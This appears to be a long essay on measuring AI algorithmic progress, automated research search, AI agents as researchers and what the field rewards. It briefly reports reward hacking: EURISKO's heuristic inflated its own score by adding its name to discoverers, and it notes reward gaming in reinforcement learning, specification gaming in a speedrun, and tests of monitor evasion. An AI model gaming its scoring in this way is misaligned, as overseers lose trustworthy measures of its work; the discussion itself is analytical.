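Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which doesn't show up in the pretraining loss. Benchmark scores do reflect it, but most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right.

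Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets an ability c, and each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a slope s. The predicted score is

score = σ(s · (c − d))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If s is 1 and the model is one unit better than that, it scores 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models.

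To separate algorithms from computing power, Ho and colleagues assumed that

c = k · ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of more computing power, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

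The figure is very rough. It depends on a k estimated from only 12 models, and the estimates differ between the three model families, with about 4× a year for LLaMA 2 and about 20× for LLaMA 3.1. The full range is 1× to 50×. The method also assumes that k is constant, meaning that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict this assumption, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have enough data to test it.

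Other estimates are somewhat lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an estimate of about 3× a year, based on the falling price of running open models, and a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, so the higher figure of 6× doesn't show that progress has sped up.

The ranking of models and the measured speed of progress also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

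Better data counts as algorithmic progress in these estimates, because it raises scores without adding computing power. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes it in the definition. It is difficult to separate gains from data from gains due to other algorithmic changes, because losses on different collections of text can't be compared and a training recipe that suits one data set may not suit another. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a large comparison in which most older web data sets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new data set.

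### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders also have to guess how much computing power the leading companies use. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high.

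If so, outsiders have probably underestimated how much algorithms contributed. In Ho and colleagues' equation, overestimating F threefold lowers b by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, which is about seven months of progress at their estimated rate. The estimated yearly rate would be too low only if the overestimates had grown over time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides some outside support for Kaplan's claim. After spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computing power as the reason for the speedup. METR's best guess was that AI was helping with the research.

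METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speedup could give competitors a roadmap. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent outsiders from doing for 2026 what Gundlach and colleagues did for 2023. Outsiders can estimate the total, but they can't list the innovations or test them one at a time.

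### A proposed limit on loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to decide when AI developers should pause. Developers would share common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

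Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token. The loss of 2.58 in the earlier example corresponds to a perplexity of 13, as if the model were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's main figures come from its own internal code, which is far more predictable than ordinary text:

| Model | Log-perplexity (L) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
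| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |

A limit on loss would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms, unlike a limit on computing power. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, so a fixed limit on operations soon stops covering models it was meant to cover. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish made a similar point about rules that apply only above 10^26 operations, and Anthropic now recommends a limit of 10^25.

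It would not take reinforcement learning into account. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method with different units. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
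| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal.

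The case for a limit on loss is that entirely new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that loss remains a useful measure after benchmarks stop being useful. But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. More should appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. So developers could use the loss to decide when to stop and look for new dangers, but not to decide which dangers to test for.

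Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task well. He adds that the measure becomes less reliable once companies have a reason to manipulate it. A company could do so just by changing its tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 18. If the passage is 20 tokens long, the average loss is 0.90. If the company switches to longer tokens and the same passage becomes 18 tokens long, the average is 1.00, though the model predicts the text no worse. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

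Kaplan would rather combine several safeguards, including capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. Capability scores would have caught o3. But they would again require people to choose benchmarks and replace them as they stop being useful, a problem Pachocki turned to loss largely to avoid.

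## Records of automated search: improvements found by machines

Software now finds some efficiency gains itself. The usual method is to propose a change, score the result, keep the change if the score is better, and repeat. It works on anything a computer can score, including the code that trains a neural network.

Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch (2026) is a very simple automated search. An AI agent edits a single file of training code, trains a model for at most five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts new text (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, *pAI/MSc*, 2026). In a run reported in *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, a loop of this kind tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and gained about 11%.

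The score doesn't depend on why a change helped. One change might improve training of any length, while another, such as a higher learning rate, might help only because the run stops after five minutes. If both lower the loss by the same amount, the loop keeps both. It can also keep changes that do nothing. If 1% of useless changes look better by luck, testing 700 useless changes would add seven to the recipe. An explanation takes time and doesn't raise the score, so no step of the loop produces one. But someone who knows why the last change worked will probably propose a better next one.

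### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat built a program called AM at Stanford in the 1970s. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics for creating new concepts and judging how interesting they were. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied it to the number of divisors of each whole number, it picked out the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM proved nothing, and its ideas got less interesting as it moved away from the starting concepts.

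Lenat blamed AM's limitations on its fixed set of heuristics, so he built its successor, EURISKO, to change its heuristics too. EURISKO designed fleets for a space-combat game that won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat had regularly reviewed its results and discarded bad ideas, and he took about 60% of the credit. EURISKO also scored its heuristics by how much they contributed to valuable discoveries. One heuristic got almost the highest possible score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

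In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown asked why AM's small changes had so often produced real mathematics. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics. One program tested whether two lists were equal by checking that their first items matched and that the rest of the lists were equal. Without the check on the first items, (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) count as equal, because the program tests only whether the lists have the same length. This leads easily to numbers, since the number three is what all lists of length three have in common.

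Much of AM's success therefore came from Lenat's choice of notation. Consistent with this, small changes to heuristics written in Lisp rarely produced useful ones, and Lenat designed a different notation for EURISKO. In the same year, Ritchie and Hanna complained that the published descriptions of AM didn't fully match its code. That made it harder for readers to judge how much the program had done by itself.

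### AlphaEvolve

Random changes to a modern program usually break it. Language models propose more sensible ones, because they have learned from a great deal of human code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that uses them in the loop:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs in its database and puts them into a prompt.
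3. Two Gemini models propose changes to the code. The faster one, Flash, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful one, Pro, supplies deeper ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best of the correct programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to avoid this. The system can run several separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. A program with a mediocre score can then stay in the database long enough to lead to a better one.

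AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, for matrices of complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because a program can split a large matrix into blocks and use the method again at every level. For matrices with 4,096 (4⁶) rows and columns, AlphaEvolve's method takes (48/49)⁶ times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer.

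AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods using gradient descent. It made 15 changes to parts of the program such as the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss. Anyone can check the method by multiplying it out, but that doesn't explain why the changes made the search succeed, which is the same sort of question as why Muon works.

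The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers is much easier to understand. Google's scheduling software, Borg, wastes capacity when a machine runs out of processor cores but still has free memory, or the reverse. Novikov and colleagues (2025) print the rule in AlphaEvolve's white paper. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free cores and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

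−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the machine with the highest score gets the job. For a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory, two machines might compare like this:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 cores, 32 GB | 5 cores, 80 GB |
| c and m | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Score | −3 | −5.25 |
| Free after the job | 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 core, 64 GB |

The rule chooses machine A. On machine B, the job would leave 64 GB of memory with only one core to use it. The terms c and m favor machines with plenty of room, and the two ratios favor jobs that use cores and memory evenly. An engineer can see this from the code and predict where the rule might do badly, for instance when a job needs a third resource the formula leaves out. The code doesn't explain why all four terms should count equally. Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing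 capacity worldwide.

Other results are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, mentions a circuit for Google's next AI chips that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive. Engineers can use a counterintuitive circuit if they can verify that it always gives the right outputs. Google accepted an AlphaEvolve circuit for an earlier chip only after such a check. No similar check exists for a training recipe, which may work on one model and fail on the next.

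Several groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In January 2026, a related system called TTT-Discover sped up a piece of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, by more than 15% over the best human version. The experts who set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed.

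People still need to understand the problem well enough to write the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If an evaluator leaves out a constraint, the search can reward programs that violate it.

### AI agents as researchers

In AI research, someone has to decide what to test and what would count as an answer. Contests to train models quickly give mixed evidence about whether AI agents can make these decisions. METR counted four records in the language-model contest credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. In a similar contest with small images, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening the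 training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

A benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning tests invention more directly. On each task, an agent has to improve one part of a system or algorithm and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. Agents are still far from reliably beating methods designed by people. They are better at tuning a method than at inventing one, which fits the results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the image contest.

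Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used questions with no single score for success. These were the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions.

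They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing failed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 project collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' main weakness was in deciding what to do with a bad result. Their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. A human reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats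 and narrowing their claims.

A second run of the project on tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. Stronger models have come out since the study, so the scores are probably out of date. The contrast between good engineering and poor judgment is more informative than the scores, since it appeared with two models and two sets of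 software.

### A counterexample that came before its explanation

In mathematics, a result can be certain before anyone understands it. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, (x, y) → (x, y − x²). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point, is 1 everywhere.

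The Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. Such a map can't send two points that are very close together to the same output, so the question was whether it could merge points that are far apart. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that polynomial maps with a constant determinant and functions that merge points are both easy to find, but a map with both properties is hard to find. Stephen Smale included the conjecture in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the 21st century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

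On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting Claude Fable with work that led to it. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to

(u³z + u(3u + 1)y², y + 3xu²z + 3x(3u + 1)y², 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The first point is easy to check by hand because x and y are 0, u is 1, and only the −1/4 remains. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day.

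The check did not explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted a day later on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why the map looked like a miracle. It consists of three polynomials, each with at most 120 coefficients to adjust. The Jacobian determinant of a map of this size could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to be zero. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find a map that worked.

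Tao then rebuilt the example from an idea that other mathematicians had already put in geometric terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could be L. Near any one of those pairs, though, the cubic determines which root is L's. If L is t − 1 and the roots move slightly, L's root is still the one near 1. Tao added a condition that keeps L's root separate from Q's and fixes how L and Q share constant factors.

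This gives a map that merges some distant points but no nearby ones. Its inputs are cubics, and they form a four-dimensional shape that isn't equivalent to ordinary space. Tao therefore restricted the inputs to a three-dimensional slice. For one type of slice, a polynomial change of coordinates turns the remaining inputs into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

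The explanation replaces more than a thousand unexplained cancellations with one step that still looks lucky. It also suggests what to try next, such as multiplying polynomials of other degrees, which nobody would guess from the formula alone. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when Tao wrote. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations while working out the explanation.

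### The Fields medalists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The medalists accepted that AI can solve important open problems, but objected that AI companies use the number of solved problems as a benchmark when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

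In 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), 25 Fields medalists argue that open problems have served as landmarks because solving one usually required a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the new ideas, sometimes for decades, until students could learn them from a textbook. Companies that race to announce answers can leave too little time to write up the new ideas and credit earlier work. The medalists also worry about students, who are given problems mainly to develop their abilities.

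Some mathematicians who agreed about the value of understanding still disliked the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind pointed out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. On this view, computer-checked proofs by machines give them more to build on. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, argued that universities and journals had rewarded the production of papers for decades, and that the medalists had missed a chance to change this. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that the field's economics rested on mistaking results for the real product of mathematical work long before anyone trained a model.

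The Jacobian counterexample gives both sides some support. Mathematicians could rely on it at once, as Nguyen would expect, but its value as a source of new ideas depended on further work. That work took about a day for a formula that fits in a social media post, but it could take years for a long machine-written proof.

AI researchers who don't explain why a method works take a bigger risk than mathematicians who don't understand why a theorem is true, because a training recipe that has done best in every test so far can still fail on a larger model, while a proved theorem stays true.

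### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can recover some understanding even from a system that offers no explanations. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in it that grandmasters didn't already have:

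1. They searched AlphaZero's internal values for directions that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They treated each direction as a possible concept.
2. They used examples of each concept to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if this helped on new positions.
3. They removed concepts that the games of strong human players could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.
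4. They gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles.

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the solutions. They saw the concepts only as examples, without verbal explanations, so they had to work out the ideas themselves. The group was very small, and practice with this unusual type of puzzle could account for some of the improvement.

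The test of teachability is probably the most useful part of the method for AI research, because it lets researchers check that they have extracted something real before they ask an expert to spend time on it. Researchers could study the training recipes from an automated search in the same way. They would look for an idea that the successful recipes share, then check whether it helps another system, or a person, choose good changes for an unfamiliar model. Testing would be harder than in chess, though, because each test requires training a model.

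### Agents that work on theory

Automated search could also look for explanations directly. Abdelmoneum and colleagues built a system to help with machine learning theory, and they describe why theoretical work is harder than improving a training script. Autoresearch has one file to edit, runs that end within minutes, and a score that a computer can calculate. A theorist may have to choose among very different kinds of ideas, and the value of a new theory may not be clear for years.

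In Abdelmoneum and colleagues' system, the user supplies the main idea as a hypothesis, and 23 specialized agents review the literature, attempt proofs, run experiments and write a paper. The system is meant to need no more than ten human interventions, compared with the roughly 1,000 prompts that such a project often takes with ordinary AI tools. A single planning agent tended to settle too quickly on a generic plan, much like the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Abdelmoneum and colleagues got better plans by having three agents argue, one for practical relevance, one for mathematical rigor and one for a clear story.

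They also found that the agents working on proofs and the agents running experiments picked up each other's blind spots when they shared too much. The system now keeps them mostly apart and lets them exchange results at fixed points. These lessons come from building the system, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The software can check that a paper has all its required parts, but not that its theory is correct or new.

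A theory's ability to predict new results is one part of its value that is easier to score. Researchers could give an agent the results of half their optimizer comparisons, ask for a theory, and count how many of the other results it predicts. The agent would have to make its predictions before seeing those results, which would rule out purely post hoc explanations. It might still find a formula that predicts well without giving a mechanism, as scaling laws do. The researchers could therefore also ask it to predict what will happen when they disable the supposed cause, and then run the experiment.

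## Counts and surveys: what published research values

Researchers are more likely to look for explanations if explanations help them publish papers and find jobs. Several studies have tried to find out what the field rewards by categorizing passages in papers, interviewing researchers or counting claims. These studies can show what authors say they value, what reviewers accept and what other researchers cite, but not whether a different balance between performance and understanding would have led to better AI, because nobody can observe the same field with other priorities.

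### What highly cited papers say they value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The results therefore describe the field before chatbots. The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, and marked every property that a sentence treated as desirable in research. They began with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they came across them. They labeled more than 3,500 sentences and ended up with 59 values. These were the most common:

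| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Understanding for researchers was another of the values. It wasn't among the six most common, so at most 77% of the papers expressed it. But these shares are a poor measure of the balance between values within a paper, because one sentence was enough for a value to count. A paper with 20 sentences praising accuracy and one mentioning understanding would count once for each.

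The sentences are often ambiguous. The team labeled "it is worth examining why this combination of priors results in superior performance" as valuing performance, though it is really a request for an explanation. In a sentence labeled as valuing understanding, Santurkar and colleagues write that the reasons for batch normalization's success are still poorly understood. Their study investigates a mechanism, so at least one such paper was among the most cited of its year.

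The ranking is more reliable than the individual labels. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, but much of that could be chance. If two people each marked a value in a random 5% of papers, they would agree about 90% of the time, mostly on papers that neither had marked. Corrected for chance, agreement on the labels was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different annotators' rankings of the values was 0.80.

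Choosing papers by citations probably also favors papers that improve performance. Anyone who trains a model with Adam has a reason to cite the paper that introduced it, while only people interested in how Adam works need to cite an explanation. The sample shows what the field used and admired, which may differ from what most researchers were working on.

Over the same period, the share of these papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Birhane and colleagues argue that values such as efficiency and scale suit large technology companies. That is plausible, but the two trends could also have a common cause, such as the falling price of computing power.

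A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covered far more papers in much less depth. The researchers used word lists, checked against about a thousand hand-labeled sentences, to search 226,600 computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. One of these values combined understanding of phenomena with theoretical grounding. In AI subfields, seven of the ten became more common over the decade. The most likely explanation for most values rising together, and the one Jiang and colleagues give, is that authors learned to advertise their work more explicitly. The increase doesn't show that one value gained at the expense of another.

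Neither study measured how much money, staff time or computing power goes into finding out why methods work. A company could publish ten papers on interpretability while using nearly all its chips to train larger models, and a count of papers would not show this. Paper counts are probably more misleading for the leading companies, which have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret but fewer reasons to hide an explanation of what a neuron does.

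### How benchmarks became the standard

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the emphasis on performance to a funder's decision. They interviewed 45 people, including former program managers at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and searched archives from the field's early decades.

From the 1950s to the 1980s, DARPA gave leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Researchers had many theories of intelligence but couldn't agree on what made one better than another. Some wanted a theory to resemble the brain, some wanted it to resemble the mind, and others wanted it to be mathematically rigorous. Computers were too weak to run realistic tests that might have settled the matter. DARPA's program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched how nervous a speaker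 seemed and how the other grant-holders reacted.

Funding collapsed in the late 1980s after expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, did not perform as promised. DARPA then began funding progress on narrow tasks such as machine translation and measuring it with benchmarks, which let a funder compare two projects without understanding either. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list the four parts of a typical benchmark: a prediction problem, a data set divided into training and test examples, a scoring rule and a public ranking.

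Koch and Peterson call the eventual result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. Deep learning did best on the benchmarks because it gained most from larger data sets and faster chips, and it crowded out most other approaches. To check this, they estimated the rate of new papers on each of five approaches to AI, using 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They think the field gave up explainability and energy efficiency, among other things, for accuracy.

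Their history is also one of the better arguments for benchmarks. They conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because the field had stopped setting its own agenda. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* goes further and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, because people who reuse it will gradually fit their methods to it. Machine-learning researchers put it online for everyone to use, and the field advanced anyway.

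The paper counts show that deep learning displaced its rivals, but not that the rivals would have succeeded with more support. Relying on one method is also different from not understanding it, and may even help researchers understand it. When nearly everyone trains the same kind of network, an explanation of how the Adam optimizer trains that network is useful to far more people.

Freiesleben and Zezulka show that a benchmark score is a sound estimate of how a model will do on new examples of the same kind if the developers didn't use the test examples to build the model, the examples are independent samples from one source, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, researchers can also use scores to compare training recipes. To conclude that a field is making progress on image recognition in general, they need further assumptions, each supported by its own evidence. Scores can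 therefore help researchers establish that a gain is real and identify which part of a method causes it, but not explain how that part improves the model.

### Claims to be the state of the art

In AI papers, "state of the art" usually means the best score so far on some benchmark. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, counted how many papers accepted at six conferences used the phrase in their abstracts.

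| Conference | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53% | 41% |
| AAAI (AI in general) | 37% | 36% |
| ACL (language) | 33% | 20% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 29% | 24% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 25% | 28% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 22% | 23% |

Across all six conferences, the share fell from 33% to 29%, but the number of such papers rose from about 2,900 to about 6,000 because the conferences grew. Searching for a phrase is a crude measure, since it would include a paper that investigates why state-of-the-art models fail and miss one that claims "the best performance". The large drop at ACL could reflect a change in research or only in vocabulary.

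Oh then examined what it takes to come first on ten public leaderboards that rank models by their average over many tasks or data sets. For every pair among the top models, usually the top 20, Oh ran three checks on the model with the better average. The checks were whether its lead was more than a fifth as large as the lead's typical variation from task to task, whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would still be ahead without the fifth of the tasks that favored it most.

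Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one task out of ten and loses by 1 point on each of the other nine. A's average is 0.3 points higher, so A ranks first. But A wins on only 10% of the tasks, and removing the one it wins puts B ahead. A's lead is also tiny compared with how much the gap between the models varies across tasks, so A fails all three tests.

On MMLU, a language benchmark, 39% of the comparisons failed at least one test. On a forecasting benchmark, the failure rate depended on the scoring rule. With the same models and data, it was 62% using the average error and 75% using the average squared error, which lets one bad data set dominate. Using more tasks didn't help much, since the failure rate on MMLU was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

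A lead that fails a test can still be real, unlike the reported gains that vanished in re-runs. For example, a model may have the best average because it is excellent at a few tasks. But the failures show that first place often supports a narrower claim than "state of the art" suggests. Oh tested leaderboards and didn't check the statistics in individual papers, so we can't infer from the study what share of papers had adequate evidence for their claims.

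Better methods have long been available. Demšar recommended suitable statistical tests in 2006, and a few leaderboards already publish confidence intervals. Reporting how many tasks a model wins requires no new experiments. Oh gives three reasons why most authors still don't do it: authors who hedge are at a disadvantage against those who make bold claims; readers tend to read "ranks first on this benchmark" as a claim of general superiority anyway, because the field has no standard words for the difference; and conferences don't penalize claims that go beyond the evidence. Reviewers add to the pressure by asking for comparisons with the latest leading method.

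If that is right, no author can fix the problem alone. Oh wants conferences to change their guidelines together. The explanation is plausible but rests on argument. A direct test would give reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with a bold claim and one with a careful one, and compare the scores.

Diaz-Rodriguez believes that reviewers also treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so a small experiment that isolates one mechanism looks less serious than a large system, even if the experiment explains more. Diaz-Rodriguez makes the same complaint about theory, where a difficult theorem about an idealized network may lead to no observable prediction about a real one. A count of papers that put every theorem under "understanding" would therefore include a lot of work that doesn't explain how any current model behaves.

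### If ideas become cheaper

AI may be changing the balance by making ideas easier to produce. If it speeds up some stages of research more than others, delays may move to later stages, such as testing and checking. This effect is probably stronger for large models, where a test takes a lot of computing power, than for small ones, where a researcher can often test an idea in an afternoon. It is probably also stronger for explanations than for recipes. An automated search can test a long list of guesses about what will improve a score, but someone has to design experiments to distinguish between the competing explanations of Muon.

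### What conferences have changed

Conferences have mostly responded by asking authors to disclose more. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and later required broader impact statements. Oh points out that current standards do more to help people repeat an experiment than to help them judge whether a comparison supports its claim. Medicine has rules for both. The CONSORT checklist requires authors to disclose how they ran a trial, and the GRADE system rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation.

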